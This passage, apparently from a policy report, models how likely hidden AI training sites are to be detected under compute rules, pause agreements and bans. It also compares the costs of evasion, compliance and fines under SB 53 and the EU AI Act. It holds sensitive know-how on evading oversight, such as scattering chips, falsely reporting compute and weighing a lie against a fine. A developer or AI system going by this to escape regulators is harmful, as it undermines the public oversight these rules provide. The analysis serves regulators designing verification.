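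C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0)*b*<sup>*m*</sup> + C(*n*, 1)*b*<sup>*m*−1</sup> + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* months out of *n*. Over 24 months, with a penalty equal to the reward, the developer can expect 92% of the reward against one visit, 53% against six and 14% against twelve. With a penalty ten times the reward, six visits are enough to cut the expected gain to 1%.

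The expected gain never reaches zero unless the inspector can visit every month, so in this version of the game the developer always cheats with some probability. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and letting a verifiable random draw decide. The odds are the same as before, but the developer now complies as long as any visits remain. Without this commitment, an inspector who expected compliance would stop visiting. After the last visit, though, the developer can cheat freely. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could avoid this problem by fixing the overall frequency of random visits instead of their number.

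Surprise also lowers the penalty an authority needs to deter cheating. Avenhaus describes a case in which a thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds a violation, and the inspectee gains more the longer it goes undetected. With no other inspection, the penalty has to exceed the whole gain from a year of cheating. Adding one flawless inspection during the year reduces the minimum penalty to half of that gain if the inspectee knows the date, and to about 37% if not.

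These results bear mainly on data centers whose owners have declared them. An inspector can't visit a site that nobody knows about.

### A simple model of a scattered run

Many hidden objects are harder to conceal than a few when inspectors check a random sample. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, examines how inspectors could look for nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink network. If they checked a random tenth of the satellites with a method that works 90% of the time, each warhead would have a 9% chance of discovery. The chance of finding at least one of five would be about 37%. By the same arithmetic, the chance would be 17% for two hidden objects and 96% for 34.

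Unlike satellites, which are in a public catalogue, there is no list of small computing sites to sample from. Discoveries happen at unpredictable times, so the natural measure is each site's detection hazard.

Let λ be the chance that outsiders discover a given site in a given month, *N* the number of sites and *T* the length of the run in months. If every site has the same small hazard and discoveries are independent, the chance that outsiders find at least one site is

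*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*NT*)

The product *NT* measures exposure to detection in site-months. The hazards below are invented to show how the formula behaves, but the site counts come from Rahman's simulated two-year runs.

| Hazard per site-month | 2 sites | 34 sites | 4,706 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2% | 9% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.02% | 1% | 15% | Nearly 100% |
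| 0.0006% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 50% |

At a hazard of 0.2% a month, a single site would stay hidden for about 42 years on average, but the first discovery among 34 such sites would come after an average of 15 months. The run with 4,706 sites has even odds of escaping notice only if the hazard is about six in a million per site per month. A developer who spends billions of dollars on tiny sites would therefore need to hide each one almost perfectly.

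The nuclear cases suggest that a hazard of 0.2% a month per site may be too high for a well-run project with dozens of sites. Governments hid nuclear programs for about ten years on average, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.8% a month for a whole program. At 0.2% per site, a 34-site training run would have a total hazard of 6.8% a month, eight times as high. For the run to have the same total hazard as the nuclear programs, the hazard per site would have to be about 0.025% a month. Training runs differ from nuclear programs, but the comparison shows that an assumed hazard could easily be ten times too high.

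Because only the product of sites and months matters, a developer can't escape by hurrying. Doubling the sites to 68 and halving the time to 12 months leaves 816 site-months, as before. The real change would be for the worse, because setting up a site creates risks of its own. If each new site adds a one-off risk *s*, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − exp(−λ*NT* − *sN*)

With *s* at 1% and λ at 0.2%, the chance of discovery is 86% for 34 sites over 24 months, 90% for 68 sites over 12 months and 95% for 136 sites over six months. In practice, doubling the sites wouldn't quite halve the time, because extra copies reduce efficiency.

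A shorter run reduces the risk that people who know about the whole project will expose it, because that risk depends on time and hardly at all on the number of sites. If a core team has a 1% chance each month of giving the project away, its cumulative chance of doing so falls from 21% over two years to 11% over one. Including the other risks, the overall chance of detection is 89% for the two-year run and 91% for the one-year run. On these numbers, a shorter run does not improve secrecy, although the model would be ready sooner.

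### When size matters and discoveries spread

Large sites are easier to find than small ones, so λ should depend on size. Suppose that it is proportional to the number of chips at a site, *c*, raised to some power *a*. A developer with a fixed total of chips has fewer sites if they are larger, and the combined hazard is then proportional to

*c*<sup>*a* − 1</sup>

Splitting the chips across sites makes discovery less likely if *a* is greater than 1, more likely if *a* is less than 1, and makes no difference if *a* is exactly 1. If all 544 chips of the 34-site run were kept in one hall for two years, with the hazard of a 16-chip site still at 0.2%, the chance of discovery would be about 5% for *a* = 0 (where size makes no difference), 24% for *a* = 0.5, 80% for *a* = 1 and nearly 100% for *a* = 1.5.

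The value of *a* probably changes with scale. The hazard seems to rise steeply near 10 megawatts, but a hall with 544 chips would draw only about half a megawatt. At that scale, most of the risk comes from people, and one hall involves fewer of them than several would.

A low registration threshold, like the one in the draft treaty, can change this by giving staff at a larger site an offence to report. The site's hazard of detection then rises even if no inspector can see it, which makes the scattered arrangement more attractive to the developer.

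The basic formula also assumes that the first discovery ends the project, which may be wrong. With a hazard of 0.2% per site per month, outsiders would find an average of 1.6 of the 34 sites over two years. If none of those discoveries exposed the rest of the project, the developer would lose about 5% of its chips and could finish the run. The 80% in the table would then be the chance of losing at least one site, which would be a minor setback.

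Let *r* be the chance that the discovery of one site leads investigators to the rest. If the developer replaces any site it loses, the chance that the whole project comes to light is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*r*λ*NT*)

For the 34-site run, that is 15% if *r* is 0.1, 56% if it is 0.5 and 80% if it is 1, meaning that one discovery always exposes everything. Doubling *r* would help an authority as much as doubling its chance of finding each site, and it might cost less. Some provisions of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would help by allowing inspections of suspected sites based on credible information, protecting people who come forward and voiding contract terms meant to silence them.

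Independence between sites is another convenient assumption. All 34 sites might share a supplier, a payment method or a weakness that investigators may or may not know about. Suppose the hazard is the same for every site and is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.38%. The average is still 0.2%, but the chance of discovering at least one site falls from 80% to 55%. Using a single best guess for an uncertain shared hazard therefore overstates the chance of detection.

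### Gan's model of a pause agreement

Discovering a violation is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the delay before discovery. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. Each pays for monitoring and then decides whether to comply or to advance in secret, which Gan calls a breakout.

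Monitoring produces proof of a breakout at random times, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The other country has *w* months to respond. For a breakout by the follower, this window closes when the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. If monitoring produces proof before then, the leader restarts its own program and the two countries race. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

Gan gives the outcomes these values for each country:

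- 3.2 for a successful breakout
- 2.5 for mutual compliance
- 1.0 for a race
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances.

The chance that no finding comes in time is exp(−*mw*). A country that breaks out therefore expects

3.2 × exp(−*mw*) + 1.0 × [1 − exp(−*mw*)]

Complying is at least as good if this is no more than 2.5, which means that exp(−*mw*) can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms gives the condition for deterrence:

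*m* ≥ ξ/*w*, with ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032 a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, and the chance of a finding within those 12 months is only 32%.

Such a low chance is enough because the cheater has more to lose than to gain. A successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than compliance, while a race is worth 1.5 less. Avenhaus derives the same rule for arms control in general. If undetected cheating gains *d* and detected cheating loses *b*, the chance of detection has to exceed *d*/(*b* + *d*) to deter cheating. Here that threshold is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

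A country that attempted a breakout at that level of monitoring would still succeed 68% of the time, so monitoring that is enough to deter a breakout is far from enough to prevent one. Deterrence also depends on how much the country's government values a breakout. If it valued one at 3.9 instead of 3.2, the required chance of detection would be 48%, and monitoring designed for 32% would not deter it.

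An authority that wanted to prevent breakouts would need a much higher standard. Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). In Gan's example, a 90% chance of timely detection would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. That much monitoring would lower each country's payoff by 5.2 on Gan's scale of values, but the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would accept gives a 49% chance of catching a breakout in time.

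### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the countries keep adding chips during the pause, so compute doubles every six months. The frozen models don't change, and the leader keeps the same lead. But a secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. This shortens the response window and raises the monitoring needed for deterrence, ξ/*w*.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
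|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so neither country would renew the agreement once its value fell below that, which happens just before month 19. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years. If monitoring cost half as much, Gan's agreement would hold until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. With a two-month delay between a finding and the response, the agreement would end at month 11. An agreement between more equal rivals is harder to keep. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

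Gan describes the example as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would fall behind for a time but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

The threat to restart may not be believable either. Gan's main example uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project scenario that the rest of the model draws on. Under that scenario's risks, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart for the first six months of the pause, even after finding proof of cheating. During that time, no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. The agreement would work only between months 6 and 10.

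How quickly the window shrinks depends on whether the agreement restrains hardware as well as research. Gan has compute growing fourfold a year. In the world Rahman assumes under the draft treaty, better hardware and higher spending together would raise compute by only about 9% a year, so compute growth would hardly change the window. Better algorithms could still shorten it.

The follower in Gan's model also advances its whole normal program in secret. A developer limited to scattered chips would make slower progress, which lengthens *w*. If inefficiency doubled the window from 12 to 24 months, half as many findings a month would be enough to deter. Inefficiency therefore helps the authority by raising the evader's costs and giving everyone else longer to notice. But scattering also makes findings rarer for a given amount of money. If it halved the rate of findings and doubled the window,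 the two effects would cancel.

### The least reliable check

All the models so far consider one way of cheating at a time, but a real evader can choose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify four ways to break rules on large-scale AI:

- lying about what declared chips were used for
- declaring a use honestly and hoping nobody notices that it breaks a rule
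- running undeclared work on declared chips
- using chips that nobody has declared.

A rational cheater picks the evasion route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest check. If four routes have detection chances of 95%, 90%, 80% and 20%, the average is 71%, but the cheater takes the last route and faces only a 20% chance. Raising the 95% to 99% would not make the cheater more likely to be caught.

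Extra checks on the same way of cheating do help. If an authority had two independent methods of finding hidden chips, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 36%, slightly more than deterrence requires in Gan's example. A third such method would raise it to 49%. For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from security features inside chips to interviews with staff.

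However, the methods have to be independent. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews both depend on employees being willing to talk, so a developer can weaken both by hiring only loyal people. Baker and colleagues list three layers that rely on people or on intelligence agencies, and say it is unclear how effective each one is.

They also point out two limits to the weakest-check argument. A cheater may combine small violations, such as by drawing computing power from both hidden and declared chips. It may also accept a higher risk of detection to avoid a high cost. The second limit matters a great deal for compute, because a developer with a large declared data center might rather misuse it than build thousands of inefficient hidden sites, even if inspectors were more likely to notice.

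An authority that considered only the chances of detection could therefore put too much effort into searching for hidden sites. In a related result, Avenhaus reports that an inspector covering several categories of object should put more effort into those where a violator gains more by cheating, and that cheating will still be concentrated in those categories.

The scheme Baker and colleagues describe covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Rahman's 34-site run, with 544 chips, is too small to be covered. Because better chips and algorithms will make violations easier, Baker and colleagues see the scheme's purpose as giving governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences.

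### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows how likely a hidden computing site is to be discovered in a given period, or how that likelihood changes with the site's size. Nor has anyone measured how much setting up a site adds to the risk, or how often the discovery of one site leads to others. Gan's model assumes a value for the cost of each extra finding, and the response window is based on a guess about how AI research would progress in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking compliance and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

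Declared data centers are easier to study. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a method that checks a site's power use for the rhythm of training, five minutes at a time. It wrongly flags about 1% of innocent five-minute periods, or roughly three a day. Even the best-disguised training runs are flagged several times as often, so the difference becomes clear with enough monitoring. A rule that counted flags over a day misclassified only two of 2,000 innocent runs as training. Most attempts at disguise failed, and those that made detection harder also slowed the training or made it less effective. But the method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, which an unknown site does not have.

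An authority could estimate the hazard of hidden sites by setting up harmless ones and timing how long investigators took to find them. If the true hazard were 0.2% a month, 100 test sites would produce two or three discoveries in a year, enough for a rough estimate. If investigators found none, the test could rule out only hazards above about 0.25%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out hazards above six in a million, the level at which the largest simulated run has even odds, would take about 500,000 site-months without a discovery, or about 42,000 test sites for a year.

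## When evasion costs less than compliance: reporting rules and bans

Whether the chance of detection deters a developer depends on what the developer stands to gain by hiding. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this comparison in 1968. In Becker's account, offenders are ordinary people who weigh what they expect from breaking a law against what they could get by obeying it. For a hidden training run, evasion pays if

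*E* + *pF* < *K* + *V*

- *E* is the extra cost of training in secret.
- *p* is the chance that the authorities discover the run, and *F* is what the developer then loses.
- *K* is the cost of complying with the rule.
- *V* is the value of whatever the rule forbids.

Under a reporting regime, *V* is close to zero because the developer is allowed to train and sell the same model either way. Under a ban, *V* is the value of the model, which could be billions of dollars. A hidden run that isn't worth doing to avoid California's reporting law can therefore be profitable under a ban.

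### What compliance costs

Most of SB 53's duties fall on firms that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA, such a firm must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each new frontier model it releases. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks of using its models internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. None of these duties requires the firm to announce a training run in advance.

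Several provisions keep the burden low. Firms may redact trade secrets, and the state's public-records law does not cover the summaries on internal use. A firm that already publishes a model card with the required information does not need a separate transparency report. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

The EU requires more. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

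The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of such duties at about €1 million for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and €1.4 million at 10²⁶. The estimate covers extra internal testing, outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. It assumes San Francisco salaries and, for the smallest models considered, five additional people for three months.

These figures are rough. The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, based them on a draft by the European Parliament rather than the final Act. It called the €1 million cost negligible because it was 0.42% of the €234 million total investment in a 10²⁵ FLOP model, but that total included the purchase of a large cluster and a year of salaries. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* reports an estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that training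 alone would cost $7 million to $10 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and ten times as much at 10²⁶. For a small developer who spends $10 million on training, €1 million would be a noticeable expense.

Official estimates of compliance costs may also be too low. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and describes asking AI models to estimate the work required by a separate California regulation on risk assessments. Two of the models estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year, compared with the official 120. An AI model's guess is weak evidence too, but it is a reason to test whether hiding a run would become worthwhile if compliance cost five times as much as The Future Society estimated.

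### Hiding a run to avoid a report

The developer would lose money by hiding the run, even if nobody were looking for it and the law imposed no fine. In Rahman's simulation, the hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million on small scattered sites and $10 million in one cluster, so the extra hardware cost of evasion, *E*, is about $21 million. Even at five times the estimate, compliance would cost only about a quarter of that.

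Rahman gives no price for a single cluster at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the table below multiplies the smaller cluster's price by ten, consistent with Clark's estimate that costs rise in proportion to compute. The table also shows the cost of the scattered hardware at four to five times the ordinary price, roughly what Chinese buyers were paying for smuggled B300 servers in late 2026.

| | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
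|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one cluster | $10 million | $100 million |
| Scattered hardware at ordinary prices | $31 million | $3.8 billion |
| Extra cost of scattering | $21 million | $3.7 billion |
| Scattered hardware at four to five times the price | $123–154 million | $15–19 billion |
| Extra cost at those prices | $110–145 million | $15–19 billion |
| Estimated cost of compliance | €1 million | €1.4 million |

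The higher prices probably overstate the cost. The premium is for some of Nvidia's newest servers in China, where many rich companies can't buy them lawfully. Rahman's evader uses older chips, which have stayed cheaper in China than smuggled new ones. The premium also wouldn't apply to ordinary networking equipment, which makes up nearly a fifth of the simulated cost, and a firm hiding from California or the EU wouldn't pay it at all. The higher prices are best read as a pessimistic case for someone evading a ban that comes with a chip registry.

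The $3.8 billion is also large compared with what developers spend on the best models. A leading run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 120,000 H100s to finish in a hundred days. At the price Scher and colleagues used, those chips would cost about $3.7 billion, and their owner could reuse them afterwards. At Clark's rates, the training alone would cost $700 million to $1 billion. A firm that could afford to hide a 10²⁶ FLOP run on tiny sites could therefore train a frontier model openly for the same money.

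Transformer points out that AI companies keep building giant data centers even though they struggle to find enough electricity for them, which suggests that splitting the work among smaller sites is expensive.

A dishonest firm could cheat much more cheaply by training in its ordinary data center and reporting a false number of operations, or not reporting the run at all. *E* is then close to zero, and cheating pays whenever *pF* is less than *K*. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check them.

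Such a firm still depends on its employees staying silent. Anyone who has worked on a large training run knows roughly how big it was, and SB 53 protects staff who report certain risks and violations. An authority enforcing a reporting rule would therefore do better to audit known developers and protect their employees than to search for hidden buildings.

### When the fine is cheaper than hiding

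A firm that dislikes a rule can also break it openly and pay the fine. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* calls the penalties in the American laws small.

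If a large developer ignored SB 53 for a year in which it released one model, it would fail to publish a framework and a transparency report and might miss four summaries on internal use. If a court treated these as six violations and imposed the maximum fine for each, the firm would owe $6 million. Complying might cost about $1.5 million, and hiding the run on tiny sites would cost $3.7 billion. Compliance is the cheapest of the three only if the state punishes at least two of the violations, because a single fine of at most $1 million would be less than the cost of complying.

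On the same numbers, a false report saves the firm $1.5 million and risks $6 million, so lying pays if California's chance of discovering it is below 25%. This calculation leaves out the firm's reputation and its relations with other governments, which probably matter more to a large company than the fine.

Developers with less than $500 million in revenue face even less pressure. IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* notes that SB 53 does not specify enforcement against them. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could cross the compute threshold, publish nothing and face no fine under the law.

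SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a run that cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. Either would have made open defiance clearly worse than compliance, but both are far below the cost of hiding the run.

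Fines in the EU are much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's 7% maximum applies only to banned uses of AI. A firm with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, so lying to save €1 million would make sense only if the chance of discovery were below about 0.4%. For a small firm facing the €15 million maximum, the chance would have to be below about 7%.

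At 10²⁵ FLOP, a firm with a turnover above about $700 million could be fined more for openly defying the rules than it would spend on scattering its chips to hide the training run. Complying would cost far less than either. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, which would cost a large firm more than most fines.

A developer unwilling to comply can also keep its model out of the EU and give up the revenue it would have earned there. The Act covers only models that developers place on the market or put into service in the EU, so a firm without European customers does not need to hide anything from EU regulators.

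### When the rule forbids the model

Under a ban, the developer has no lawful run to compare with the hidden one, so *E* becomes the whole cost of the project, *C*. If the authorities stop the run before the model is finished, the developer also loses the model. Let *F* now be the fine on top of that. The project pays if its expected value exceeds its costs:

(1 − *p*)*V* > *C* + *pF*

Rearranging gives the highest chance of detection at which a developer would still go ahead:

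*p* < (*V* − *C*) / (*V* + *F*)

The next table applies this to Rahman's scattered run at 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be ten times the draft treaty's limit. It assumes a fine of $100 million. The figures for the model's value are invented, since nobody knows what a banned model would be worth.

| Value of the model to the developer | Evasion pays if detection is less likely than: ordinary chip prices (*C* = $31 million) | Five times the ordinary price (*C* = $154 million) |
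|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 13% | Never pays |
| $200 million | 56% | 15% |
| $1 billion | 88% | 77% |
| $10 billion | 99% | 97% |

A high chip price would deter developers who expect a modest return, but it would hardly matter to one who expects its model to be worth $10 billion. The fine would not deter that developer either. It would have to be about $9.9 billion if the chance of detection were 50%, or about $2.5 billion if the chance were 80%.

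Becker's theory suggests that a government can save on policing by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. Heavy fines work badly here because a court can't collect more than a firm owns, and someone planning a covert run could put it in a company with few assets beyond the chips. Prison sentences don't have this limit, and managers may fear them more than a fine that shareholders pay. But a ban on very valuable models would depend mainly on stopping runs before they finish.

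These calculations leave out running costs and assume any discovery happens before the model is ready. If the authorities find the run later, the developer may already have copied or used the model, so the true thresholds could be higher.

### Can a developer use what it can't sell?

A firm that sells a secretly trained model reveals that the model exists, which is a strong objection to the idea that ordinary companies would train covertly. Under a ban, selling the model would come close to admitting the violation, so the firm would have to earn its return by using the model privately, perhaps for research or trading.

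If private use is worth a tenth of what open sales would bring, a model worth $1 billion on the open market is worth $100 million to the evader. At ordinary chip prices, the chance of detection needed to deter the project then falls from 88% to 35%. At five times the ordinary price, the project costs more than it is worth even if it is never detected.

The objection is weaker under a reporting regime, because a release reveals the model but not how much compute went into it. A regulator who saw a surprisingly strong model could ask for the training records. The developer might reply that better methods explained the model's abilities, and that could be true. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it thinks OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of hard science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems.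 The further training probably took less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's original training, though some of the gain came from running the model for longer on each question.

A strong model is a good reason for an audit, but it doesn't prove that the developer crossed a compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission may not need that proof, because Article 51 also allows it to classify a model by its abilities.

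Governments are the main exception. A state can use a secret model for intelligence, cyberattacks or weapons research without offering it to customers, so it may keep most of the model's value. The same is true of a company that wants the model mainly to speed up its own AI research. Regulators who relied on watching the market to enforce a ban would miss both.

### Licences and forced delays

Licensing falls between a reporting regime and a ban. The developer may train and sell the model if the authority approves, so the forbidden part is the chance of refusal plus the time spent waiting:

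*V* = *rW* + *D*

*r* is the chance of refusal, *W* is the value of the model and *D* is the cost of the delay. With a 5% chance of refusal and a model worth $1 billion, *V* is $50 million before counting the cost of any delay. Subtracting the $21 million extra cost of a scattered run at 10²⁵ FLOP would leave about $30 million to set against the risk of getting caught. A 10% chance of losing $300 million would cancel that out. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the extra cost would be far too high.

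The United States came close to licensing AI models in 2026 without passing a law. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, forcing the company to withdraw them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

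OpenAI's next release followed a similar course. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The center argues that these steps together amount to licensing and that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The center often criticizes President Trump, but the dates support its account of how little choice the companies had.

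Delays of 12 and 18 days would not justify training on tiny scattered sites. If a developer lost all of a model's revenue for 18 days, the model would have to earn about $430 million a year for that loss to match the extra cost of scattering at 10²⁵ FLOP, and about $75 billion a year at 10²⁶. The break-even revenue would be even higher in practice, since some customers would wait and others would keep paying for the older model.

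Hiding the training would not have avoided these delays, because the government restricted access to finished models, and a company that wants millions of customers can't conceal a launch. A developer gains from secret training only if the rule applies to training itself or to the use of a model inside the company.

Unpredictable rules could still make secrecy more attractive. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that in October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. A developer who can't estimate the chance of refusal may assume the worst and do more work in secret before telling anyone. But the episode also showed that the government could, at short notice, impose a loss much larger than the fines in SB 53, which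 makes open defiance riskier.

A licence can even benefit an established company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. A licensing system that keeps out weaker competitors can be worth more to licensed firms than the paperwork costs them, so the firms best able to afford a hidden run may have the least reason to attempt one.

Congress is considering three bills that would give the government clearer powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much a developer could gain from secrecy.

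| Bill | Main control | What secret training could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Little, if the developer plans to release the model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Little, unless the developer keeps the model for itself |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government tests before internal or external use, with possible limits on how fast abilities or resources grow | Testing before internal use, and the limits on growth |

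The SAFE AI Act would create the strongest reason to hide. A limit on growth in abilities, or in the resources used to develop models, works like a partial ban. A company held back by such a limit while competitors abroad moved ahead might value the forbidden training very highly.

The bill would also make hiding harder by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who works alongside the staff is more likely to notice missing chips, engineers or money than an inspector who visits once a year. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. A company that expected strict limits would therefore have a long time to prepare, restrained only by the general threat of emergency orders, which the Commerce Secretary could issue almost immediately.

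### Staying below the threshold lawfully

Many developers can avoid a rule without hiding anything. A developer that trains a smaller model, keeps honest records and stays below the threshold has broken no law, so it faces no penalty and gives up only model quality. A simple test for distinguishing this from evasion is whether the plan would still work if the regulator saw all the records.

A developer whose planned run is just over the threshold loses little by shrinking it. Suppose that it plans a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cuts it by 10% to stay under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. By the relation between loss and compute in Google's DiLoCo experiments, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, would be about 0.5% higher. The developer would save perhaps €1 million on a run that cost about $11 million. A developer at the frontier would have to cut its run a hundredfold,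 from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the same relation gives a loss about 25% higher. Lawful avoidance should therefore be common just below a threshold and rare among the leading firms.

Developers can also shift work into activities that the rule doesn't count. Epoch AI gives the example of the model phi-4, where generating artificial training text took about a quarter as much compute as the main training. The AI Act counts this compute, but the Biden order did not. Developers also train separate models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI finds that current rules leave out the compute this takes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for deciding what to include, since two honest developers could otherwise report different totals for the same work.

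Distillation raises the same problem on a larger scale. Harned describes a company that trains a large model but never offers it in the EU, then uses it to train a smaller one that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. If only the smaller model's training counts, the company can sell it in Europe without the extra duties. Harned doubts that this would work reliably, because the Commission can classify the smaller model by its abilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), New York's RAISE bill covered smaller models distilled from large ones, though at that stage it applied only to developers who had spent at least $100 million on compute.

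The wording of a rule can make it lawful to split a training run across data centers. According to Harned, one provision of the Biden order counted a run of 10²⁶ operations only if it was done in a single data center above the order's cluster threshold. A developer who divided the work among smaller centers would have been outside that provision without concealing anything. SB 1047 and SB 53 have no single-site condition.

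Large companies also have ordinary reasons to use several sites. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centers. Links between a developer's sites are therefore no evidence of evasion under the California or EU rules, as long as the developer reports the whole run.

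## Cheaper alternatives: stolen weights, distillation and open-weight models

A developer who wants a powerful model without oversight doesn't have to train one in secret. It can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may copy, and adapt it. It can use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It can also steal the weights of another developer's private model.

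For most purposes, these substitutes look better than a covert run. In Rahman's simulation, an evader needs 625 sites, $441 million of hardware and two years to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for free in 2024. The evader's model would still be weaker, because it would be too small for its training budget. The best open-weight models now trail the best private ones by roughly four to eight months. If that gap holds, a developer who waited would have an open-weight model as capable as today's best private ones long before a two-year covert run could finish.

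| Route | New training compute | Main expense | Model obtained | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert scattered run | 10²⁵ FLOP or more | $31 million or more for hardware | Weaker than some free models | Suppliers, staff, investigators |
| Adapting an open-weight model | From under a thousandth to about a fifth of pretraining | A few chips, or many for heavy training | Some months behind the frontier | Almost nobody |
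| Distillation | Perhaps 10²³ FLOP, plus a pretrained model to start from | Access to the stronger model | Uncertain, and best in the skills copied | The stronger model's provider |
| Theft | None | An espionage operation | The frontier on the day of the theft | The victim and its government |

Under a ban, evasion is worthwhile when the model's expected value exceeds its costs, so a substitute that costs a hundredth as much can be worthwhile even if the resulting model is much less valuable.

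### How far the free models trail

Using an index that combines many tests of ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the lag was about three months.

Other measurements give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags from autumn 2026 of about seven months in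 reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber abilities.

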